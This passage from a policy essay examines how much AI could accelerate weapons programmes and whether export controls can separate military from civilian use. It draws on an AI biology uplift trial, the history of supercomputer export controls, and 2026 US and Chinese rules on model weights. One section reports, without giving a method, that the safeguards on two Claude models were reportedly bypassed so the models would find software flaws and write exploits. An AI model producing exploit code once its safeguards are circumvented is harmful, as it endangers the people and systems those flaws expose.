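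The trial would probably have missed even a substantial effect on the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete them. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner could not tell, which helps explain the result. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn from a video than from a written answer.

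These results are weak evidence of how much AI would help a state's weapons programme. A state can hire people with doctorates and give them years of practice, so it already has the manual skill that the participants lacked. Its experts would also notice many of the mistakes that misled the beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why trained researchers have reported larger benefits from AI. But experts already know much of what a model would explain to a beginner, so the trial can't show whether their benefit would be larger or smaller than 1.4. The trial's models are also out of date, as the newest came out in August 2025.

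Anthropic has assessed a more relevant group, well-resourced actors who intend harm. In its June 2026 safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such actors, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer has little reason to tell regulators that its product is more dangerous than it is, although a reputation for powerful models can also be good for business. "Significantly" is also a judgement that cannot be converted into months saved.

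### From a faster task to a finished weapon

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, Kirgis's group or Hong's team timed a weapons programme. Getting from their findings to a finished weapon takes some arithmetic, for which computer engineers have a formula called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that design and simulation take up 40 percent of a programme's time and that AI makes them 10 times faster. The other 60 percent takes as long as before, and the 40 percent shrinks to 4. The programme now takes 64 percent of its original time, so it runs 1/0.64 = 1.56 times faster. If AI did all of the design and simulation in an instant, the remaining 60 percent would still limit the gain to 1/0.6 = 1.67.

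The table applies this to a ten-year programme that spends four years on design and simulation, three on testing and three on production. These figures are made up for the example.

| What AI speeds up | Length of the programme | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 1 |
| Design, 10 times | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| Design, so that it takes no time | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Design, 10 times; testing, 2 times | 4.9 years | 2.04 |
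| Design, 10 times; testing and production, 2 times | 3.4 years | 2.94 |
| Everything, 10 times | 1 year | 10 |

Once design is 10 times faster, even better design software could save this programme less than five more months, while making testing and production twice as fast would save three years. Anthropic has already run into the same problem in software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human reviewers became the bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

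The overall speedup depends heavily on how much of the work is design. If a military only wants better guidance software for a drone it already manufactures, design might be 90 percent of the work, and making that part 10 times faster would make the whole project 5.3 times faster. A new missile that needs a new engine and a new factory would gain much less.

The formula also assumes that each stage begins when the last one ends, but in real programmes the stages overlap. If workers are still building the factory when the engineers finish the design, finishing the design sooner does not shorten the programme.

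The assumption that AI leaves the amount of testing unchanged is more doubtful. If better simulations let engineers skip one of the three years of tests, the programme in the example would take 5.4 years instead of 6.4. That is a speed-up of 1.85, above the supposed maximum of 1.67. But AI could also produce so many promising designs that testing takes longer, much as it produced more code than Anthropic's reviewers could easily handle.

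A programme could also benefit from AI without finishing early. Its managers could keep the original deadline, have the engineers compare ten times as many designs and end up with a better missile. They could also do the same work in the same time with fewer specialists, which would matter most to a state that has few of them. In both cases the overall speed-up would be 1, meaning no speed-up at all, even though AI had helped.

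Whether AI can speed up testing and production is the most important question, and the answer will vary from one test to the next. The robotic laboratories in the Genesis Mission could run material samples day and night. They could not make a flight test much shorter, and testing how a component ages in storage will remain slow unless scientists find a reliable way to imitate aging. Production depends on machine tools, raw materials and suppliers, and better planning can only partly make up for a shortage of any of them. If robots did all of this work, the bottleneck argument would no longer hold and the last row of the table would apply. The evidence on software, mathematics and beginners in a laboratory does not suggest that weapons programmes are near that point.

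### Knowledge that is hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make a related argument about why weapons spread slowly. They argue that states find it hard to copy the most advanced weapons, even after stealing the plans, because these weapons have become extremely complex and much of the knowledge behind them is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. This knowledge is also spread across large organisations, so no single engineer could take it to another country. Gilli and Gilli contrast imperial Germany, which imitated Britain's new battleships before the First World War, with China, which has had difficulty matching the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

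If this is right, AI should help an imitator less than its performance on written tests suggests. A model learns mainly from what people have written or recorded. It can explain the theory of a jet engine, but an imitator's problem is more likely to be a turbine blade that cracks for reasons its makers don't understand.

The laboratory trial gives this argument some support, since beginners found demonstrations on YouTube more useful than any model. But the trial also suggests that the argument can be taken too far. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people who had only the internet managed it. Experts may overestimate how tacit a skill is because they learned it from a mentor themselves.

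Another reply is that a state doesn't always need the best weapon. China's trouble building a fighter like the F-22 is weak evidence about whether a smaller country could build a crude missile that can reach its neighbour's capital. Building such a missile also takes tacit knowledge, but less of it, and engineers can tolerate more mistakes.

AI might also help people acquire tacit knowledge faster. Engineers learn from failures, and a model that analyses sensor data from every cracked blade could help them learn more from each one. They would still have to make and break blades, but their training would take less time.

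Some knowledge that looks tacit to outsiders is written down in test reports and notes that an organisation keeps private. The American weapons laboratories are already training a model on such files. Anyone who stole the weights of such a model might get a usable summary of experience once scattered across thousands of documents, but not the experience that nobody recorded.

Gilli and Gilli's argument concerns imitators, which is its most important limit. Engineers in the United States, Russia and China have built missiles for decades, and they can use AI for the written part of the work and do the rest themselves. AI could therefore widen the gap between experienced weapon-makers and everyone else. For the experienced ones, the main limit on speed would be the availability of test ranges and factories.

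## What happened when states controlled supercomputers as tools of weapons research?

From the 1980s to the 2000s, the United States and allies including Japan limited exports of supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, because they helped people design weapons. The same supercomputer could forecast a monsoon, trace polluted groundwater or simulate a nuclear explosion, so officials faced much the same problem they now face with AI models.

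### Why weapons designers wanted fast computers

Building a simple atomic bomb doesn't require a supercomputer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, notes that engineers designed the first ones with slide rules. Fast computers help more with later generations of weapons, because designers who want a smaller or more efficient warhead can simulate changes and carry out fewer test explosions.

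Computers became even more valuable to weapons research when nuclear testing stopped. In 1996 the United States, Russia and many other countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, so a state that keeps to it cannot set off an old warhead to check that the rest still work. Johnson (1997), in *Export Controls*, told Congress on behalf of its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), that the United States had turned instead to laboratory experiments, data from past tests and computer simulations. Russian officials wanted fast computers to check their warheads too.

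A simulation of a warhead needs good measurements from real explosions. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) summarises a Department of Energy study of which countries would benefit most from faster computers. The study concluded that the benefit depended even more on the quality of a country's test data than on the complexity of the weapon it was developing. China's nuclear programme stood to gain the most. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers after their tests in May 1998. Because Russia already had so much testing experience, it would gain less, mainly confidence in its existing weapons. A state working on its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. Export controls could therefore do more to slow the improvement of existing arsenals than to stop new states from building a bomb.

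### A limit that kept rising

To tell exporters which computers required a licence, American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating estimated a machine's maximum speed, but real programs might run much more slowly.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four groups. Western Europe, Japan and a few others could buy any computer without a licence, while Iran, North Korea and five others could buy almost nothing. A middle group, mostly in Asia, Latin America and Central Europe, needed licences only for the faster machines. For the remaining group, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, the rules depended on the computer's performance, who would use it and for what purpose. Civilian customers in these countries could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for military and weapons-related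 customers was 2,000.

The table gives the limits for this last group, based mainly on McLoughlin and Fergusson's history. The first two applied more generally.

| Date | Limit without a licence (MTOPS) | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The official definition of a supercomputer at the time |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Faster machines with more uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Officials expected 7,000 to be widely available within two years |
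| Early 2000 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Comparable machines were available abroad |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Continuing progress in the computer industry |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton thought no meaningful standard was left and favoured ending the controls |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | The rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new chips |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules an exporter would have needed a licence to sell many office PCs to civilian buyers in Russia. Officials knew they were raising the limit to keep up with the market. In *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of a report on export controls, the administration promised to review the limit every six months so that it would not restrict mass-market machines.

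The separate military limit ended in 2000. Johnson explained that the government had set it at 2,000 because it did not want to support the work of foreign weapons designers, even if they could find slower computers elsewhere.

GAO's main complaint was that officials raised the limits based on which computers buyers could get, rather than how much those computers could help develop weapons. The 1996 decision relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control. GAO found no data or analysis behind that conclusion. The study was also supposed to examine how countries of concern would use the computers, but its principal author said the government had not collected enough information.

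A limit based on danger would have been hard to set too. McLoughlin and Fergusson list military applications that include nuclear blast simulation, at roughly 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS, and weather forecasting, at 20,000 to 22,000. A limit low enough to prevent the simulations would also have prevented the forecasts. By October 2000 the limit was above both ranges. Three months later it was also above the 46,000 to 76,000 MTOPS listed for three-dimensional modelling of nuclear weapons.

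In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure counts floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type, in trillions called weighted teraflops. This suited modern machines better, but computer makers would still overtake the threshold. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise it in 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again later.

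### A guarded computer in Delhi

Officials could also approve a sale with conditions on the exporter or the customer. According to Johnson, they could restrict who used the computer, inspect its logs and output, send people to examine its programs, or monitor it remotely. Unlike a performance limit, these conditions at least addressed what the computer was doing.

An early test of these controls came in the mid-1980s, when India's government wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986, a supercomputer could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time most of the ten days would be over. But American officials feared that India would use the computer for military work or that the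 technology would reach the Soviet Union.

The two governments argued for a year over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. Negotiators reportedly dropped both demands, although the terms were secret. The governments signed an agreement in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India had asked for a Cray X-MP with two processors and settled for a less powerful model with one.

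The machine went to the national weather forecasting centre, which began using it in 1989. Americans kept watch over it despite the negotiators' concessions. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that it remained under direct US security until 1994, and NDTV reports that Cray would "sit and guard the machine".

The guards seem to have stopped at least one military use. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) retells the story, which Cray's officials used as evidence that safeguards worked. Cray had reason to advertise the episode because it wanted to sell more computers, but the episode is still good evidence that a guard can keep out people who ask openly. The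 engineers' request was also easy to recognize as outside the computer's purpose, because forecasting the monsoon was a well-defined job.

A university was harder to supervise. When the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered a second Cray, the United States and India this time could not agree on safeguards. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports that the United States proposed placing Cray representatives at the institute and India refused. India withdrew in December 1992 after a two-year dispute, leaving Cray with a finished $10 million computer that it could use only to test replacement parts.

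American officials disagreed about whether having many users made misuse easier or harder. When Cray wanted to sell a supercomputer to Israeli universities in 1994, one official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray argued that a weapons designer would not want to expose secret data on an open network. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that the Department of Energy eventually accepted the sale of the Cray but opposed some smaller machines in the same deal, because scientists working on a bomb would run less risk of detection on a computer of their own. This distinction was sensible, whereas a performance limit would have restricted the Cray more tightly than the smaller machines.

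### The shipments to Russia

The best-known failure began when two American companies, Convex and IBM, applied in 1995 and 1996 for licences to sell computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. The stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. A weapons laboratory might well need to do that, but the same computers could also simulate a warhead.

American officials asked Russia's atomic energy ministry for more information, including about another, much faster Convex computer it wanted. The minister, Viktor Mikhailov, replied that the faster computer would help "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal and that the others were for civilian work. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes how this admission made the other sales harder to approve too. Convex had offered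 to adopt a security plan, but in October 1996 the White House told the Commerce Department not to approve the applications. Licensing worked in this case, partly because Mikhailov had been open about the faster computer's military use.

The laboratories got American computers anyway. In the autumn of 1996, Silicon Graphics sold four to Chelyabinsk-70 for $650,000, and a European distributor sold the ministry an IBM system for $7 million. Neither seller had a licence. The ministry reportedly told one of them that it wanted to model water pollution from radioactive substances, but Russian officials later said the computers would help maintain the nuclear stockpile. The sales came to light through press reports and these officials' statements, not through an inspection.

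GAO counted 17 computers that had gone illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted IBM's machines back, but after two years of negotiation it accepted a compromise in which Russia moved them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre in Sarov, the closed town where the laboratory is located.

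The 1996 reform had left room for this, because exporters now decided for themselves whether a customer needed a licence. They often knew less than the government did. GAO noted that to tell a civilian user from a military one in China, a company might need information that only the US government had. Congress partly reversed the reform in a law for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to Russia, China or similar countries, and officials had ten days to object. The law also required a visit to each of these computers after delivery.

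During the visits, inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right building but not what it was being used for, and Department of Energy laboratory officials told GAO that its use was easy to conceal. An expert could have learned more from the machine's internal data, but this would have been expensive and intrusive, and the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Commerce officials said that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and considered such checks ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

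American officials also had trouble getting access to exported computers, and China allowed no inspection visits until 1998. Still, American investigators found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and it returned to the United States in November 1997. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to fall under export controls.

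Checking a computer's location would also miss an upgrade made on site. *Made in America?*, by the advocacy group Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, alleges that IBM installed a licensed computer in India and then roughly quadrupled its speed in 1997 without a licence.

### Clusters of ordinary processors

Engineers also found that they could get around the limit through parallel processing, which splits a large calculation into parts that many ordinary processors work on at the same time. They could link separate computers into a cluster for this purpose. Each computer could be slow enough to sell freely even if the cluster was fast enough to need a licence. Johnson estimated that Chelyabinsk-70 would have had a system of about 9,000 MTOPS if it had linked the computers it reportedly bought.

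India used parallel processing to replace the Cray it could not buy. The government gave its engineers $10 million, the price of the cancelled Cray, and within three years they had built Param, a supercomputer that linked as many as 256 small, readily available processors. Auerbach reports that Param sold for $350,000 and that its buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. India was also free to use it in its nuclear programme.

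People disagreed about how good Param was. According to Auerbach, the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. In 1998, American energy officials believed the series ran at only about 2,000 MTOPS, and India would not let them test it. Many calculations also run poorly when split among processors, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. A cluster with a high rating could therefore still be a poor substitute for a Cray on some problems.

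By 2001, GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all recommended abandoning MTOPS, but they did not agree on a replacement. The think tank believed no technical measure would work. The Defense Science Board had more confidence in controls on software, and GAO examined the idea of restricting the high-end connections between computers. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect limit was better than none.

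### Whether the controls bought time

GAO's 1998 findings are the best evidence for the controls. American companies dominated the overseas market, and their main competitors were in Japan, which had coordinated its controls with the United States since 1984. Russia, China and India could not easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions, and the few machines they produced themselves were worse. One American official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers put it 3 to 10 years behind the West. Russia's willingness to pay $7 million for an IBM system also suggests its scientists thought the difference mattered.

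Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, thought Param vindicated the controls. He compared Param to a homemade pistol and the Cray to an assault rifle. Cray's staff concluded instead that the government had created a competitor for them.

The Commerce Department argued that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. When GAO asked for the research behind this claim, the department could cite only the Stanford study. The argument was still reasonable, because engineers designed the F-22, which China has found hard to match, on a Cray rated at just 958 MTOPS.

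The controls probably kept fast computers out of some foreign laboratories for several years. But nobody measured whether this delayed a weapon, and it would have only if simulations, rather than test data, materials or money, were holding those laboratories back. Any delay the controls caused also depended on two countries making nearly all of the best machines.

### A computer and a model

A supercomputer was a large object in one place, so American officials could count the machines that reached Russia and negotiate over where they went next, and the Sun computer could be returned from Changsha. If a government discovers a model's weights in a foreign weapons laboratory, asking for them back achieves little, because the laboratory can keep a copy. With an open-weight model, there is also no sale to which officials could attach conditions.

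The closest thing to the guarded Cray is a model that the developer runs on its own servers. The developer has some advantages over the guards, because it can read its own logs without a foreign government's permission and cut off a customer at once. Remote access was already a concern in 1993, when Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, disconnected two powerful computers from a global network. It feared that foreign access might break the export rules, even though the computers had not gone abroad. It later reconnected them for people it had screened (Raeburn, 1993, *U.S. Computer May Have Violated Export Regulations*).

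But the guards in Delhi knew that the Cray was there to forecast the weather. A general AI model has no assigned use, so it is more like the computer at the Israeli universities. Even a guard who read every request would often not know what the request was for, as with the heat-shield project.

The chips that run AI models are much more like the old supercomputers. The United States has tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips since 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains. Clusters are a problem for chip controls from the start, because every large AI data centre is already one.

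A supercomputer supplied speed, but its owner had to supply the program, the physics and the test data. An AI model can write much of the program and explain the published physics, so denying someone a model could hold them back more than denying them a supercomputer did, especially if they have few experts. But states with secret data from their own nuclear tests would still have an advantage, as they did with supercomputers.

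## Can export controls separate military from civilian use of a model?

A government that wants to keep a model out of a foreign weapons laboratory needs a rule that makes the developer apply for a licence before sending it abroad. Export law already contains several such rules. Under most of them, officials judge software by how closely it is connected to a particular weapon or piece of equipment. This test suits a missile-guidance program, but a general research model is loosely connected to almost everything.

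### Putting a research model through the tests

A control list gives technical specifications for items, and an exporter needs a licence for any item that meets them. In a guide for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann explains how the lists apply to AI. Dual-use lists have software and technology subcategories for each type of equipment, while the Wassenaar Arrangement's military list has one entry for software and another for technology. Heat shields for missile warheads are on control lists, so the heat-shield project can serve as the example again.

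Software needs a licence if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. A program that calculates only how warheads heat up would probably meet this test. A general model that can write that program would not, because its developer built it to help with whatever users ask. Brockmann notes that some states interpret the phrase more strictly than others. Even a strict official would struggle to argue that a developer specially designed a model for warheads if it also does unrelated civilian tasks, such as planning school timetables.

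The words "or modified" widen the control slightly. If a missile manufacturer fine-tunes the model on secret measurements from warhead flights, it has modified software for a listed item and needs a licence to export the result. But the manufacturer wants to keep that version at home, while the general version crosses borders every day.

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This includes blueprints, formulae and manuals, and Brockmann thinks it could conceivably include trained models. However, exporters need a licence only for technology "required" to reach or exceed the performance levels set in the control list. Suppose the list covers heat shields that survive above a certain temperature. The recipe for a suitable material is required, since nobody can make the heat shield without one. A general model may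 save the engineers months, but it is not required, because they could reach the same temperature without it. Speed is not part of the test, so even proof that a model made weapons research twice as fast would not make the model subject to export controls.

If the model gives an engineer abroad a new recipe, the recipe could be controlled technology even though the model is not. But the developer may not know that this answer exists among millions of others. Officials know even less, because software and information cross borders invisibly. Brockmann says officials may need digital forensics to prove a violation.

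Export controls generally exempt basic scientific research, information in the public domain, and software that anyone can buy or download without restrictions. Much of what a model can explain about re-entry comes from published research, so it would be exempt.

Catch-all controls, by contrast, cover items that are on no list. They apply if an item is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, including work on delivery systems, or to a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. A developer who knows that a customer is designing a nuclear missile therefore needs a licence to send that customer the weights, even if the model is general-purpose. It is hard for the developer to know this, because the customer has no reason to mention the missile. Catch-all controls also leave out much military research, because the army of a country under no embargo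 can use the model to work on conventional weapons.

| Test | General research model | Same model after fine-tuning on secret warhead data |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed or modified for a listed item | No, it serves every field | Yes |
| Required to reach the controlled performance | No, engineers can get there without it | Possibly |
| Exempt because it is public | Yes, if the developer publishes the weights | No |
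| Catch-all control | Only if someone knows or suspects the end use | Yes, if it goes to a nuclear missile programme |

Brockmann suggests that exporters look for signs of a model's purpose in how developers made it. Basic learning algorithms have too many applications to count as required. Training data is better evidence, because someone has to select, label and package most of it with a goal in mind. Arms manufacturers often prepare or commission their own data, which makes the resulting model easier to classify. This supports Khlaaf and her colleagues' argument for concentrating controls on training data, but only for specialised models. Brockmann accepts that armed forces may also use off-the-shelf models, and that controlling every transfer of those would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

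He recommends that states say more clearly which end uses should trigger controls, publish guidance on the two phrases, add list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and extend military end-use controls to more destinations. These reforms are sensible for surveillance and targeting software, but they would do less about research assistance, because clearer guidance on "specially designed" would mostly confirm that the phrase doesn't cover a general model.

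### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to avoid these questions by controlling the most capable models regardless of their use. Its AI Diffusion Rule, best known for limiting chip exports, also added the weights of advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) to the American control list, under the number 4E091. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, developers needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials would normally refuse one for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad in data centres built around American chips.

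The threshold was 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) floating-point operations of training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces this figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order and notes that California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses it. Such a number is useful because a developer can calculate it from its own records, without anyone having to ask what a customer is designing.

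The rule restricted the export of weights, but a foreign engineer could still get help over the internet from an American model whose weights stayed in the United States. The Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies still relied on them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. The rule might have stopped a state from copying a model and altering it in secret, but it would have done little about ordinary research assistance.

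President Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. The National Law Review found that the department had only issued a press release and told officials not to enforce the rule, though many people, including ChinaTalk, describe it as rescinded. As of July 2026 the text was still in the federal code, so the department could have revived the controls on weights without writing a new rule. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The department planned to issue a replacement by the end of September 2026 that would "formally rescind" the old rule.

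Meanwhile, officials used chip export controls to restrict the transfer of model weights indirectly. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider exports of one class of advanced chip to China case by case. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

### The letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that it needs a licence. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In response, it disabled both models for all users, including Americans.

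On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the same day that the government had approved Mythos for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

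The public record of these events is incomplete. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis of the first letter in detail, but the department published neither letter, and the National Law Review says only that the first one "reportedly" relied on that basis. It is also unclear how the episode ended. According to a heading in a 6 July trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government, the department had revoked its order on Anthropic's models. Later that month, the National Law Review wrote that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. Both could be true if Anthropic kept the limits by agreement, but outsiders have no published order to check.

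The reason for the first letter is known only from press reports, which Mayer Brown summarises. An American company reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users who bypassed the safeguards could have the models find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The government's concern was therefore cyberattacks and foreign military intelligence, not missiles or research in general. Mayer Brown thinks reports of the models' abilities gave this concern a factual basis. According to the firm, Anthropic responded by blocking all users because it could not block only foreign ones at short notice.

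The first letter cites two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on "military-intelligence" uses and users, which lets the department demand a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a user in countries that include China and Russia. This catch-all control depends on purpose, but the department used it to restrict every foreigner, regardless of nationality or purpose. Mayer Brown says a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

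The department also did not apply the test that normally keeps general models outside the controls. According to Mayer Brown, the letter does not identify any item that the models are necessary or required to develop, produce or use. The letter also treats remote access as an export, contrary to the three earlier opinions. Members of Congress had introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, has sued to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers.

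The order stopped both military and civilian use rather than separating them, and officials then let some users back in. The worry was about one capability, but the licence requirement applied to the whole model, so a chemist who relied on Fable to analyse experiments lost access to it because of what it could do to computer networks.

Mayer Brown suggests that in future the department could publish the technical features that worry it in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know the limit. This would be more orderly and fairer than a private letter, but the rule would still be based on capability.

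### China's draft

China's government proposed published thresholds on 16 October 2026, when its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) points out that the catalogue lies outside China's dual-use regime. Officials can therefore restrict a model without deciding whether it is dual-use.

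For large models, the draft covers the weights and other core technology, such as source code, architecture designs and methods that make training or inference more efficient. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations of training;
- at least two trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights;
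- capability at a "global leading" level, meaning a place in the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model had crossed the compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. The parameter condition already covered four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

The two measures diverge because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any one piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

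6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use at a time and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. One of the four models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. Its developer would have to train it on roughly 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters worked on every token, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A limit on compute alone would therefore miss some very large models. But developers choose the number of parameters, and ChinaTalk notes that they could keep a model just under two trillion.

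The top-ten condition is the hardest to apply. According to ChinaTalk, the draft refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms but names no particular ranking. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. A weak but popular model might qualify, and a company could not always tell before release whether its model would. However, the condition does not go out of date as the supercomputer limits did, since there is always a top ten.

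Other entries in the draft depend on purpose or data. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of high-performance AI agents for sensitive settings such as defence, and of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, unless such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the developer meets other conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the data condition with the size and ranking conditions, but the law firm treats them as separate.

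The Ministry of Commerce, answering questions on the day the draft came out, said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and to encourage open-source development. It denied targeting any country. It also cited growing applications in space and defence as a reason to restrict solar technology. This is true, but it shows that a dual-use argument does little to narrow down which technologies to control. ChinaTalk thinks several of the AI entries, including the one on frontier models, are meant to protect intellectual property, and notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies whose production China dominates.

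The ministry defined an export more narrowly than the Commerce Department had in June. It said the main question was whether restricted technology moved abroad from China. The table shows what the ministry proposed for a model above the thresholds.

| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online access, through a website, an app or a direct connection to their own software | No licence |
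| A lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | No licence |
| Installation on a cloud the Chinese company owns abroad | Automatic licence |
| Other local installations abroad | Licence |
| New publication as open source | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

A foreign weapons laboratory could therefore use the most capable Chinese model online without a Chinese export licence, unless some other rule stopped it. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes the underlying idea as separating a capability, such as a set of weights, from the products and services that companies build on it. That separation makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology under Chinese control, but it does not stop foreign armed forces from getting research assistance.

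One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters must judge for themselves whether they need to register. They have to state the recipient, the user and the end use on the form, according to ChinaTalk, so purpose remains part of the process. Through registration, the ministry mainly learns who is exporting what. Registration is not a licence, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to confuse the two.

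The comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin wrote that it was still unsettled which technologies would be controlled and which activities companies must register. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), from 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

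### What published weights do to the controls

A licence requirement can't retrieve weights that a developer has already published, and legislators have mostly accepted this by exempting public material from export controls.

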